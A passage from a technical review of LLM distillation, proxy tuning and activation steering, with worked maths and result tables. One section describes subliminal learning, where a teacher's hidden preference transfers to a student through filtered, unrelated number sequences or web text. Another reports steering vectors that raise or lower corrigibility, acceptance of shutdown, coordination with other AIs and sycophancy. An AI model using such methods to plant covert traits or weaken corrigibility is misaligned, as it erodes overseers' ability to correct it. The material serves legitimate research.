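A student that concentrates on the teacher's most likely tokens can become overconfident in them. In *Diversity-Aware Reverse Kullback-Leibler Divergence for Large Language Model Distillation*, Luong, Tran and Chen (2026) measured an average confidence of 0.91 in students trained with reverse KL, compared with 0.75 for forward KL. The reverse KL students were more confident than their teacher. Their output was also more repetitive, with 60 per cent of word pairs distinct, compared with 75.5 per cent for forward KL. But a second measure of diversity showed almost no difference between the two.

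Gu and colleagues had reported a more favourable result when their LLaMA students classified film reviews. The MiniLLM student's confidence matched its accuracy better than a forward KL student's did, with an average gap of 0.099 instead of 0.191. The two findings are compatible, because choosing between two labels barely involves the many unlikely tokens where Luong and colleagues locate the problem.

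Their explanation is easy to check on the three-token example. Suppose the student's probabilities are (0.48, 0.26, 0.26), so that the first token is exactly right and the other two are wrong. The gradient of the loss with respect to a token's logit is

$$q_j-p_j\ \text{(forward)},\qquad q_j\Big(\ln\frac{q_j}{p_j}-D(q\,\|\,p)\Big)\ \text{(reverse)}$$

For the first token, the forward KL gradient is zero, so training doesn't change the logit. The reverse KL gradient is 0.48 × (0 − 0.327) = −0.157, so training raises the logit even though it was already correct. This reduces the total probability of the two wrong tokens, which lowers the loss without correcting the balance between them. Luong and colleagues prevent this by giving the mismatch among the remaining tokens a fixed weight, instead of one that falls as the first token's probability rises. In their tests, this improved the quality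 and diversity of the answers.

Li, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Reverse KL as Adaptive Entropy Distillation*, split reverse KL another way, into one part that draws the student towards tokens to which the teacher gives high probability and another that rewards the student for spreading its own probability across tokens. Their method puts more weight on the first part where the teacher's probability is concentrated on a few tokens, and more on the second where it is spread out. With a Qwen3 teacher of 4 billion parameters and a student of 0.6 billion, the student's average Rouge-L score was 29.6, compared with 28.4 under plain reverse KL and 32.3 for the teacher.

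This doesn't really cure overconfidence, though. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, their formulas make the ideal student more confident than the teacher wherever the teacher is less uncertain than in an even choice among about 220 tokens, which is the case at most positions in ordinary text. The gain may come largely from cutting off unlikely tokens, which is nearly the opposite of what Luong and colleagues set out to do.

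### On-policy distillation at scale

MiniLLM was meant to compress models. By 2026, several developers were using on-policy distillation to merge them. They first train separate specialists, for instance in mathematics and programming, and then distill them all into one student.

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, describes the procedure in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). It fine-tuned each specialist model and trained it with reinforcement learning in its own field. The final model then learned from more than ten of these teachers by minimising a weighted sum of reverse KL divergences, one for each teacher, on answers it wrote itself. Each teacher guided it in that teacher's field, such as mathematics or programming. DeepSeek had previously used reinforcement learning to train a single model on all kinds of task together. According to the company, distillation largely avoids the loss of performance that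 often comes with that approach or with merging the specialists' weights. The same kind of interference also affects sums of task vectors.

Other developers have adopted similar methods. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes twelve specialists of 250 billion weights each. They would not all fit in the processors' memory at once, so the developers loaded them in turn into the same space. Training the student on text from the specialists would have been simpler, but it would not have corrected the student in situations that arise from its own errors. *Motif 3* (2026) lists seven specialists, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes two, one for reasoning and tool use and the other for helpfulness, safety and conversation.

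The developers disagree about how much of the teacher's output to use. The Motif team used only the probability that the teacher gives to each token the student wrote, which takes the fewest computing resources. DeepSeek considers this too noisy and often unstable, so it compares teacher and student across the full vocabulary at every position. This requires more than 100,000 scores per token for each teacher, which is too many to store, so DeepSeek saves the teacher's final activation vector and multiplies it by the output matrix $W_U$ when it needs the logits.

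Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, compared training signals that need different amounts of computation on a mathematics model with 1.5 billion weights. Using only the sampled token worked about as well as using the student's 4, 16 or 64 most likely tokens. Using only the most likely token was clearly worse, because small changes in the student keep altering which token that is. The sampled token alone therefore seems to be enough for a small model with one teacher, but the experiment can't show whether that remains true with ten teachers and much longer answers.

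### When a stronger teacher does not help

The loss doesn't depend on the size of either model, but a large gap between them can still make distillation less effective. Li, Zuo and colleagues summarise research since 2019 in which a much more capable teacher sometimes made the student worse. One team put a model of intermediate size between the teacher and the student to narrow the gap. Another found that small models learned less from the long reasoning of strong teachers than from simpler material. When Gu and colleagues tested MiniLLM with teachers of different sizes, larger teachers produced better students, but the largest teacher was only 12 times the size of the student.

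Experiments by Li, Zuo and colleagues suggest that size is often not the real obstacle. They started with a student of 1.5 billion weights that had already learned to reason from DeepSeek's R1. One teacher, JustRL, was this same student after further reinforcement learning. The other had 7 billion weights, came from the same training pipeline as the student and scored slightly higher than JustRL on competition mathematics. Distillation from JustRL closed more than 80 per cent of the gap between student and teacher, while distillation from the larger model did not improve the student.

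They then made JustRL the student. When the teacher was JustRL's own earlier version, from before reinforcement learning, JustRL lost everything it had gained from that training. When the teacher was the 7-billion-weight model, JustRL fell to almost exactly the same level, even though this teacher scored higher than JustRL. A teacher's score is therefore a poor guide to what the student will learn. Distillation copies the teacher's choice of tokens, and two models from one pipeline make nearly the same choices whatever their size. A different 7-billion-weight teacher, which had been through further reinforcement learning, did help the original student.

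Li, Zuo and colleagues conclude that distillation works only if the teacher has knowledge the student lacks and reasons in a similar style. The similarity in style shows up in the overlap between the tokens to which each model gives the highest probability. This overlap rose from about 72 to more than 91 per cent in successful runs and hardly moved in failed ones. If the styles differ too much, fine-tuning the student on the teacher's written answers first helps. After the team did this with 200,000 answers, on-policy distillation worked better throughout. All the evidence comes from mathematics.

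Long answers are also difficult to train on, because the further the student writes, the less its text resembles what the teacher would write and the less useful the teacher's scores become. When the teacher took over after 1,000 tokens, the share of correct answers was 37 percentage points higher than when the student continued, but after 16,000 tokens it was only 2 points higher. Training went best with answers of up to 3,000 or 7,000 tokens and became unstable at 10,000 and above. This is a problem for models that work as agents, whose records can run much longer.

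Mismatched vocabularies make it hard to train a student on the teacher's token scores, just as they rule out adding one model's logits to another's. This is one reason developers often distil within a model family. Training on the teacher's written answers avoids the problem, since the student can split the text into its own tokens. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) partly solves it by calculating the loss only over the tokens on which the two vocabularies agree, which loses any information in the teacher's other scores.

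### Subliminal learning

A student can also learn traits from its teacher unintentionally. Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that a trait can pass to the student through text unrelated to it, and called this subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. The experimenters tell a teacher that it loves cats and ask it to continue sequences of random numbers. They discard every answer that contains anything but numbers and fine-tune a student on the rest. The student then names cats more often than before when asked for its favourite animal.

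In the experiments by Cloud and colleagues, the trait did not pass between models that had started from different random weights. They offered a mathematical reason for this, and *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives a simple version of it. Let $\theta_0$ be the weights that both models start from and $\tau$ the change that made the teacher love cats, which is a task vector. If training on the numbers changes the student's weights by $\delta$, its squared distance from the teacher changes by

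$$\lVert\delta-\tau\rVert^2-\lVert\tau\rVert^2=\lVert\delta\rVert^2-2\,\delta\cdot\tau$$

For a small $\delta$ the last term dominates, so the student moves towards the teacher whenever $\delta$ points even slightly in the direction of $\tau$, whatever the training text is about. This argument applies only if both models start from the same weights $\theta_0$.

Tang and colleagues have since found that a common starting point helps but is not essential. They trained thousands of small students on number sequences from teachers with a favourite animal, and compared them with control students whose teachers had none. The table shows the share of students that were more likely than every control to name the animal, and the median increase in probability among those students. The first three rows are for Pythia models with 160 million weights.

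| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median increase (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same initial weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different initial weights and order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different size (160 and 410 million weights) | 18% | 1.9 |
| Different architecture (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

Even the lowest of these shares is well above chance. Most increases between different models were small, but a few were large, up to 61 points for models with different initial weights. Among OLMo models, sharing the same initial weights gave no advantage when the pre-training data differed.

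Some of the signal must therefore be in the numbers themselves. To test this, Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's sequences with random numbers that had the same frequencies. These still produced 40 to 92 per cent of the effect in Pythia models, but only 5 to 36 per cent in OLMo models.

Nief and colleagues doubt that the effect is robust. They fine-tuned a Qwen model with 7 billion weights using LoRA adapters and found that the transfer depended on the adapters' rank, the width of their thin matrices. The transfer was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the prompt. A student that had acquired a preference for wolves named them in 50.4 per cent of its answers when tested with the standard instruction used in training, but in only 12.9 per cent without it, compared with 8.9 per cent before training. Tang and colleagues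 obtained transfer when training all the weights, but in a base model about forty times smaller. Neither result shows how strong the effect would be in a large commercial model.

On-policy distillation can pass on a preference too. In another experiment by Tang and colleagues, the student continued ordinary web text and the teacher supplied only its probabilities. The team screened out every passage that mentioned the animal. The preference transferred more reliably than with number sequences and after less training, partly because the teacher rated animal words as likely continuations even where none appeared in the text. When the team removed 43 animal-name tokens from the loss, the transfer dropped sharply, but some remained between copies of the same model.

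## How does proxy tuning change a model through its outputs?

Distillation stores a behaviour in the target's weights, so every new target needs its own training run. Proxy tuning leaves the target's weights alone and corrects its logits each time it produces a token. Liu, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, proposed it for models that are too expensive to tune or whose weights are private. The correction comes from two small models, one tuned and one untuned. All three models process the text so far, and the program combines their logits:

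$$z = z_{\text{large}} + \alpha\,(z_{\text{tuned}} - z_{\text{untuned}})$$

The difference in brackets is the offset, and its strength $\alpha$ is 1 in most experiments. After the program picks a token, all three models continue from the longer text. Running three models for every token takes extra compute, but the large one needs no further training. The offset changes from token to token because the small models' outputs depend on the text, whereas a steering vector usually stays fixed and affects the logits only through the target's remaining layers.

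Suppose the vocabulary has two tokens and the large model gives them logits of 2 and 1, so the second token has a probability of 0.27. The untuned small model gives both tokens a logit of 1, and the tuned one gives them 0 and 3. Subtracting the untuned logits from the tuned ones gives an offset of (−1, 2). Adding this offset to the large model's logits gives (1, 3), which raises the second token's probability to 0.88. If tuning had not changed the small model's logits, the offset would be zero and the probability would stay at 0.27.

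With $\alpha = 1$, the same terms can be grouped differently:

$$z = z_{\text{tuned}} + (z_{\text{large}} - z_{\text{untuned}})$$

Now the small tuned model is the starting point, and the bracket adds what a larger model gained from its pre-training. In the example, (0, 3) plus (1, 0) again gives (1, 3). This reading suggests comparing any result with that of the small tuned model alone, because if the combination does no better, one might as well run the small model by itself.

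### Instruction following in Llama 2

Liu and colleagues used Meta's Llama 2 models, which come in base and chat versions with 7, 13 and 70 billion weights. They steered the two larger base models with the offset between the 7B chat and 7B base models, and compared the results with Meta's own chat models. Their measure was the share of the gap closed:

$$\frac{\text{score with proxy tuning} - \text{score of the base model}}{\text{score of the directly tuned model} - \text{score of the base model}}$$

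Here 0 per cent means no improvement over the base model, and 100 per cent means that proxy tuning matched direct tuning. The table gives the 70B model's results in per cent. AlpacaFarm measures how often GPT-4 rated the model's answers above those of an older OpenAI model. ToxiGen measures how often the model continues a list of hateful statements with toxic text, so lower is better. TruthfulQA consists of questions that invite common misconceptions.

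| Test | 70B base | 7B chat alone | 70B with proxy tuning | 70B chat | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm | 3.7 | 82.5 | 88.0 | 90.4 | 97 |
| GSM8K | 9.6 | 23.0 | 32.0 | 51.8 | 53 |
| ToxiGen | 67.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 100 |
| TruthfulQA, multiple choice | 42.3 | 55.9 | 59.2 | 68.3 | 65 |
| TruthfulQA, open-ended | 53.9 | 81.3 | 85.1 | 79.6 | 121 |

Liu and colleagues report that proxy tuning closes 88.1 per cent of the gap on average, though the scores in the table give 87. It closes only about half the gap on school mathematics, where the 70B model's extra ability should matter most, but more than 100 per cent on open-ended TruthfulQA, which raises the average.

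The average also overstates the large model's contribution. By the same measure, the 7B chat model alone would close 76 per cent of the gap. Base models often fail these tests because they don't answer the question at all, and a small chat model is enough to fix that. Proxy tuning still beat the 7B model on every test except ToxiGen, where both scored zero, so the larger model's pre-training does help, but it accounts for about 11 of the 88 percentage points in the average.

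On open-ended TruthfulQA, an answer counts only if it is both true and informative. The proxy-tuned model gave true answers more often than the 70B chat model (92.3 against 85.8 per cent) and informative answers slightly less often (92.8 against 93.8 per cent). Liu and colleagues suggest that direct tuning may damage some of a model's knowledge, while proxy tuning leaves it intact. When they increased the steering strength $\alpha$, truthfulness kept rising, but informativeness peaked at $\alpha = 0.4$, perhaps because the model declines to answer more often when strongly steered.

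On TruthfulQA, the chat model received a system message telling it to be honest and not to share false information, but the two base models did not. Part of the offset therefore comes from the prompt and part from differences between the models, and the experiment can't separate the two effects.

In the 13B model, the offset changed the most likely token at 13.5 per cent of positions on GSM8K and 24.6 per cent on ToxiGen, most often near the start of an answer. In arithmetic, it had more than twice as much effect on the left side of an equation, where the model sets up a step, as on the right, where it only has to write the result. On TruthfulQA, it made openings such as "There is no scientific" more likely. This fits the view that instruction tuning mainly changes style and the approach to a problem, while the facts come from pre-training.

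Proxy tuning can also transfer a narrow skill. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned the 7B model on GSM8K's training problems, and applying its offset raised the 70B base model's accuracy to 53.9 per cent. The tuned 7B model scored 40.6 per cent alone, and a 70B model tuned directly scored 67.9 per cent. At least 99.7 per cent of the proxy-tuned model's answers followed the training set's unusual format, which puts four hash signs before the final number. Developers who have the 70B weights can do better with a LoRA adapter, which reached 63.0 per cent.

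### Why the method does poorly on code

The check against the small model fails for programming. The tuned small model was CodeLlama-7B-Python, which is Llama 2 7B after much further training on code. The scores are the percentage of problems for which at least one of ten attempts is likely to pass the tests.

| Model | CodexEval | DS-1000 |
|---|---|---|
| 7B code model alone | 68.9 | 53.6 |
| 13B base | 33.7 | 26.2 |
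| 13B with proxy tuning | 65.7 | 42.8 |
| 13B tuned directly | 78.6 | 56.9 |
| 70B base | 62.0 | 43.9 |
| 70B with proxy tuning | 70.7 | 50.6 |
| 70B tuned directly | 89.2 | 67.6 |

Proxy tuning nearly doubles the 13B model's score on CodexEval, but the 7B code model alone still scores higher. The proxy-tuned 70B model beats the 7B model on one test and loses on the other. In most of these cases, the 7B model alone would be the better choice for writing Python.

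Liu and colleagues explain this with the second reading of the formula, suggesting that more general pre-training doesn't help a model that is already tuned for a particular field. Taken literally, this can't be right, because the directly tuned 70B model scores 20 points higher than the 7B model on CodexEval. Larger-scale pre-training clearly helps with code, but subtracting one base model's logits from another's doesn't seem to provide that benefit.

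A more recent experiment supports this narrower claim. In *Rethinking Relative Policy Differences Transfer of On-Policy Distillation*, Wu, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen3 model with 8 billion weights to follow the difference between two other models, instead of adding that difference while the Qwen3 model runs. Its average score on code fell by 2.6 points with one pair of models that differed only in size, and by 6.0 points with another. The score rose by about two points when the pair was a model before and after reinforcement learning.

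### Access to logits and matching vocabularies

Proxy tuning needs the target's score for every token in the vocabulary. Log-probabilities work as well as logits, since the two differ by the same amount for every token at a given position. Many commercial services don't provide all of these scores. When Liu and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 in 2023, OpenAI's interface returned log-probabilities for only the five most likely tokens and could not continue a partial answer.

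They therefore limited the test to multiple-choice questions about recent news, where only the letters A to D matter. The small tuned model, a Llama 2 7B trained further on news articles, answered 37.2 per cent of the questions correctly. GPT-3.5 improved from 54.2 to 56.5 per cent, so even a much weaker model can supply a useful correction. The setting was favourable, though, because the team had found the articles by searching for the test questions.

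The three models must also share a vocabulary. One way around this requirement is to pair each token with the most similarly spelled token in the other vocabulary, as Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues (2025) did in *Logit Arithmetic Elicits Long Reasoning Capabilities Without Training*. This pairing is approximate because many tokens have no exact counterpart.

*Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (Hayase, Liu and colleagues, 2026) removes the need for a shared vocabulary by making each model predict the next byte instead of the next token. An English letter is stored as one byte and a Chinese character usually as three. Each byte has 256 possible values, so all models choose from the same 256 options.

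The method calculates the probabilities for the next byte by considering every way the tokenizer could have split the text so far, allowing the last token to run past the end of the text. Suppose the text ends in "the ri", and the only tokens that fit are " river", " rich" and " right", with probabilities of 0.06, 0.03 and 0.01. The next letter is then "v" with probability 0.6, "c" with 0.3 and "g" with 0.1. The number of splits to consider stays small because a tokenizer splits any finished text in only one way, so only the split of the last few letters is uncertain.

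The conversion makes the model's predictions only slightly worse. OLMo 2 1B scored 0.87 bits per character when predicting English text byte by byte, compared with 0.85 in its normal form (lower is better). The method works for tokenizers based on byte-pair encoding, which most open models use.

Hayase and colleagues then steered Meta's Llama 3.1 8B base model with the offset between the instruction-tuned and base versions of OLMo 2 1B. Llama and OLMo come from different developers and have different vocabularies. AlpacaEval 2 resembles AlpacaFarm, and MMLU is a set of multiple-choice exam questions. All figures are percentages.

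| Test | Llama 3.1 8B base | OLMo 2 1B Instruct alone | Llama 3.1 8B with proxy tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 | 0.9 | 33.5 | 33.5 |
| GSM8K | 55.3 | 51.9 | 76.6 |
| MMLU | 27.8 | 35.2 | 59.5 |

GSM8K provides the best evidence. The base model was given five worked examples that showed it how to answer each question, and the combination still scored more than 20 points higher than either model alone. The result is close to the 79.8 per cent that Lin and colleagues reached on the same base model with a full-size task vector, although the two teams tested separately. MMLU is harder to interpret because the base model scored barely above guessing, which suggests it was failing to follow the answer format. On AlpacaEval 2 the steered model only equals the 1B model, although Hayase and colleagues write that it consistently does better.

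### Does a small model's reasoning training carry over?

Since 2025, several teams have used the same formula to transfer reasoning. Ouyang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *RAST*, started from the idea that reinforcement learning mostly brings out reasoning habits that the base model already has. They took mathematics answers written by a Qwen2.5 32B model after reinforcement learning and checked which token the base model would have chosen at each position. The choices matched more than 95 per cent of the time, and differed mainly at words that begin a check, a correction or a new approach.

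If reinforcement learning changes so few choices, a small model might learn the same changes as a large one. The team tested this with published Qwen2.5 models trained with reinforcement learning on mathematics. The table shows average accuracy, in per cent, over six sets of mathematics problems.

| Target and source of the offset | Base target | Small trained model alone | Target with the offset | Target trained directly |
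|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14B, offset from 7B | 43.3 | 50.9 | 52.0 | 53.5 |
| 32B, offset from 7B | 45.3 | 50.9 | 53.7 | 58.8 |
| 32B, offset from 14B | 45.3 | 53.5 | 56.2 | 58.8 |

Ouyang and colleagues emphasise that the first and third combinations close about 84 per cent of the gap. But the steered models score only one to three points higher than the small trained models alone, so, as with Llama 2, the small model already provides most of the improvement. Still, with up to 32 attempts at each problem, the 32B model steered by the 14B offset solved at least as many problems as the 32B model trained directly.

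In Llama 3.1, the offset from an 8B model raised the 70B base model's score from 56.1 to 82.2 per cent on GSM8K, but only from 5.9 to 7.1 per cent on olympiad problems. The small model's training had included problems like those in GSM8K.

Zhang and colleagues took the offset from a 1.5B Qwen model trained on the long worked answers of DeepSeek's R1 and applied it to the Qwen2.5 32B base model. The base model's average over six tests in mathematics, science and programming rose from 35.0 to 42.5 per cent, while the small model alone scored 33.1. A 32B model trained directly on R1's answers scored 60.2, so the offset closed 30 per cent of the gap between the base model and the directly trained one.

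The steered model also backtracked and checked its work much more often. Longer answers alone don't explain the gain, because inserting "Wait" to make the model continue lengthened its answers without improving accuracy as much. When tokens were matched by spelling across vocabularies, the same small model also improved target models from the Llama, OLMo and EXAONE families, by up to 25.9 points on one mathematics test. Offsets from small models trained by reinforcement learning helped less, adding only 1.7 to 2.9 points on competition problems.

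Zhang and colleagues measured the steered 32B model at 22.5 per cent on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, and the small model at 16.2. The comparison is less favourable to the steered model than it looks, because they cut off all answers at 8,192 tokens. The same small model scored 28.5 per cent in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (Feng, Gao and colleagues, 2026), probably because it had room for longer answers.

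Increasing the strength does not widen the large model's accuracy advantage over the small model. *ProxyThinker* (2025) applied the formula to a 32B model that answers questions about images. Any strength between 0.1 and 1.0 could improve the model noticeably, but as the strength approached 1.5, its accuracy converged on that of the small model.

### Training the target to follow the offset

The offset doesn't have to be added while the target runs. Feng and colleagues use it as a reward in training, in a method they call Direct-OPD. The student writes an answer, and each token earns a reward according to how much more likely reinforcement learning made it in the small model. A penalty keeps the student close to where it started. If $\pi_S$ is the student's original probability for an answer, $\pi_+$ and $\pi_-$ are the small model's after and before reinforcement learning, and $\alpha$ is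 now the strength of the penalty, the ideal result is

$$\pi^* \propto \pi_S\left(\frac{\pi_+}{\pi_-}\right)^{1/\alpha}$$

Taking logarithms gives the proxy tuning formula again, for whole answers instead of single tokens. After training, the student runs on its own.

This produced the clearest evidence that a small model can improve a far better student, provided the student learns only what reinforcement learning changed in the small model. JustRL, the 1.5B reasoning model from the distillation experiments above, scores 51.3 per cent on the 2024 AIME. A 7B student that scored 56.7 fell to about 50 when it imitated JustRL directly, but rose to 63.1 when it learned from the difference between JustRL and the model it was trained from. A 4B Qwen3 student improved from 72.5 to 77.6 in the same way.

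Long answers are a problem here too. The model scored 48.8 per cent on AIME problems when trained on the first 2,000 tokens of each answer, but 45.6 per cent when trained on the first 6,000. Feng and colleagues think that the small models' scores become unreliable far into a text that those models would not have written. If so, proxy tuning should have the same weakness, since it relies on such scores for every token.

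The gains over the small model were less consistent in the broader tests by Wu and colleagues. Their 8B target started at 18.4 per cent on eight sets of competition problems. Adding the difference taken from a 4B Qwen3 model raised it to 45.3, close to the 4B model's 44.7. With the difference from a 4B model that had trained for longer and scored 50.1, the target reached only 46.6. But with two pairs of 7B models, the target scored seven to nine points higher than the trained source.

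The choice of model to subtract also matters. Differences between Qwen3 models barely helped targets from the older Qwen2.5 generation, whose scores changed by −2.5 to +2.7 points. When Wu and colleagues kept the trained Qwen3 model but subtracted a Qwen2.5 model instead, the same targets gained 2.3 to 6.7 points. This may be because a subtracted model that closely resembles the target nearly cancels it out in the formula, so the target learns to imitate the trained model, much as in ordinary distillation. Even then, the Qwen2.5 targets solved fewer than 10 per cent of the problems.

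## How do steering vectors change behaviour within one model?

Unlike proxy tuning, steering needs no extra models while the target model generates text. A steering vector is usually applied to the model it came from, but methods that transfer activations between models often start with steering vectors.

The best-known recipe is contrastive activation addition, which Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*.

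### Computing and adding the vector

The method starts with questions that have two possible answers, (A) and (B), one of which shows the behaviour. For example, one question for corrigibility (accepting correction) asks whether the model consents to a change that would make it use more slang. Each question gives two prompts that differ only in their last letter, which selects the answer that shows the behaviour in one prompt and the opposite answer in the other. The experimenter runs the model on both prompts and records the residual stream at one layer, at the position of the answer letter.

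If $h_i^+$ and $h_i^-$ are the two activations for question $i$, the steering vector $v$ is their average difference over $N$ questions:

$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h_i^+ - h_i^-\right), \qquad h' = h + \alpha v$$

The second formula applies the vector. At every token after the user's prompt, the program multiplies $v$ by a multiplier $\alpha$ and adds the result to the activation $h$ at the chosen layer. A positive multiplier should strengthen the behaviour and a negative one should weaken it.

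Suppose activations contain only two numbers. The first depends on the answer letter, and the second on whether the answer shows the behaviour.

| Question | Answer that shows the behaviour | Activation with that answer | Activation with the other answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | (1, 2) | (−1, 0) | (2, 2) |
| 2 | B | (−1, 3) | (1, 1) | (−2, 2) |

The average difference is (0, 2). The effect of the letter cancels because the behaviour matches A in one question and B in the other. If the model later computes an activation of (0.5, 1), a multiplier of 1 changes it to (0.5, 3) and a multiplier of −1 changes it to (0.5, −1).

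Real datasets need more than two questions to average out irrelevant differences. Panickssery and colleagues used between 290 and 1,000 questions per behaviour. In *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering*, Hao, Panda and colleagues (2025) found little benefit from using more than about 80 to 100.

### Results on multiple-choice questions

Panickssery and colleagues tested seven behaviours on Meta's Llama 2 chat models, with 50 held-out questions for each. The table shows the average probability that the 13B model assigned to the answer that exhibits the behaviour.

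| Behaviour | Vector subtracted | No vector | Vector added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinating with other AIs | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.39 |
| Corrigibility | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.83 |
| Hallucination | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.78 |
| Preferring immediate rewards | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.66 |
| "Survival instinct" | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.63 |
| Sycophancy | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Refusal | 0.56 | 0.78 | 0.86 |

The label "survival instinct" is misleading. The paper's prompts and rating instructions show that a high score means the model accepts being switched off.

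Adding the vector increased six of the seven behaviours. Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, fell slightly, although the paper describes the method as working consistently for all seven. Subtracting the vector had a smaller effect than adding it for every behaviour except sycophancy and refusal. Refusal may be an exception because the chat model already refused most of the time, so its refusal rate had more room to fall than to rise.

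The vectors also affected free text. The team asked the 7B model open-ended questions, and GPT-4 rated from 0 to 10 how strongly each answer showed the behaviour. Adding the vector raised the rating for preferring immediate rewards from 1.65 to 4.38 and for corrigibility from 2.82 to 4.70, but refusal stayed at 4.62. Fine-tuning the model on the same multiple-choice questions raised five of the seven ratings by more than the vector did.

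Steering also works on newer models. Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026) used five of the same datasets in *Sweep Less, Steer More*, choosing the best layer and multiplier for each behaviour on separate validation questions. The table shows how often the model chose the answer showing the behaviour before and after steering, as a percentage of 50 test questions.

| Behaviour | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3.5 9B |
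|---|---|---|---|
| Preferring immediate rewards | 24 → 98 | 68 → 100 | 34 → 92 |
| Corrigibility | 44 → 92 | 86 → 100 | 32 → 90 |
| Hallucination | 32 → 96 | 36 → 80 | 28 → 66 |
| "Survival instinct" | 68 → 84 | 46 → 78 | 48 → 80 |
| Sycophancy | 54 → 78 | 86 → 88 | 62 → 74 |

These gains are larger than those on Llama 2, partly because Hundia and colleagues tried multipliers up to 10, whereas the Llama 2 results all use one layer and a multiplier of 1 or −1.

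### Choosing the layer

Panickssery and colleagues tried every layer and found the largest effects at layer 13 of 32 in the 7B model, and usually at layer 14 or 15 in the 13B model. They compared layers on the test questions, which makes the best layers look slightly better than they are. But Hao and colleagues later got their best results in the same general region, at layer 15 in Llama 3 8B and layer 29 of 80 in the 70B model.

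Middle layers probably work best because earlier ones have not yet computed the behaviour and later ones have already used it. In the Llama 2 models, activations for the two kinds of answer began to separate about a third of the way through the layers. For refusal in the 7B model, the separation appeared suddenly between layers 9 and 10. A vector computed at layer 13 also worked when applied at other layers, and it worked better at some earlier ones. Its effect dropped steeply around layer 17.

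The best layer still varies between behaviours and models, and finding it takes many trials. Hundia and colleagues needed 110 steered runs per behaviour to test 22 layers with five multipliers each. They show that a simple statistic can replace most of this search. One projects the recorded activations onto the steering vector, which gives one number per activation, and calculates

$$d' = \frac{|m_+ - m_-|}{\sqrt{(s_+^2 + s_-^2)/2}}$$

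where $m_+$ and $m_-$ are the averages for the two kinds of answer and $s_+$ and $s_-$ their standard deviations. In the two-number example, the averages are 2.5 and 0.5 and both standard deviations are 0.5, so $d'$ is 4. Trying only the three layers with the highest $d'$ took 15 runs and achieved a median of 97 per cent of the best possible improvement.

### Choosing the strength

Large multipliers degrade the text. Panickssery and colleagues limited the range of multipliers they used after both GPT-4 and human evaluations showed a decline in quality. In Llama 3 8B, Hao and colleagues found that steering increased the intended answers only for multipliers between 0 and 2, and that the model produced gibberish for multipliers above 10.

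Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) offer an explanation in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*. They analyse a simplified model in which the steered activation goes straight to the output matrix. If adding the vector once raises the logit of token $i$ by $m_i$, and the token's original probability is $p_i$, then its probability after steering is

$$p_i(\alpha) = \frac{p_i\,e^{\alpha m_i}}{\sum_j p_j\,e^{\alpha m_j}}$$

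Suppose three tokens start with probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, and the vector raises their logits by 0, 1 and 2. With a multiplier of 2, the probabilities become 0.43, 0.32 and 0.26. With a multiplier of 4, they become 0.03, 0.14 and 0.84. The probability of the second token, which might be a sensible way to express the behaviour, rises and then falls as the third token becomes more likely. At very high multipliers, the model produces the same few tokens whatever the context. Taimeskhanov and colleagues observed this rise and fall in real language models too. The peak comes at a different multiplier for each prompt, so no single multiplier is best for all prompts.

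Larger models seem to need larger multipliers. Ali, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms*, found that the effect on refusal shrank from the 7B to the 70B model. They fitted a curve to this decline, but with three free parameters and only three models, it can't predict much. They also did not try larger multipliers on the larger models. When Hao and colleagues varied the multiplier in Llama 3, the 70B model reached the same peak effect as the 8B model, and its useful range extended to a multiplier of 6 instead of 2.

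How strongly you can steer a model also depends on how much general ability you are willing to lose. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) chose the strongest useful multiplier that kept losses on general-knowledge and reasoning tests within a set limit, then checked it on new questions. With a limit of one percentage point, 37.5 per cent of the chosen settings still met these requirements, compared with 72.7 per cent with a limit of three points.

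### Why steering fails on some questions

The effect of steering varies widely between individual questions, which can't be seen from average scores. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) measured this variation in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, using 40 datasets and two chat models, Llama 2 7B and Qwen 1.5 14B. For each question, they plotted the logit of the intended answer minus that of the other answer against the steering vector's multiplier, and used the slope to measure steerability. In several datasets, the slope was negative for almost half the questions, meaning that steering made the intended answer less likely.

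Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) found the same problem in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*. Across 36 datasets, steering Llama 2 7B had the opposite of the intended effect on about a third of questions, with the share ranging from 3 to 50 per cent by dataset. Changing the format of the training prompts did not help, as seven formats produced vectors that pointed in quite different directions but worked about equally well.

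One cause is the answer format. Tan and colleagues balanced the letters in their training questions, as in the two-number example, so the vector should not simply favour A or B. Steering still worked better when the intended answer had a particular letter, and that letter differed between datasets. Balancing removes the letter from the average difference, but doesn't ensure that the model responds equally to the vector whichever letter the intended answer has.

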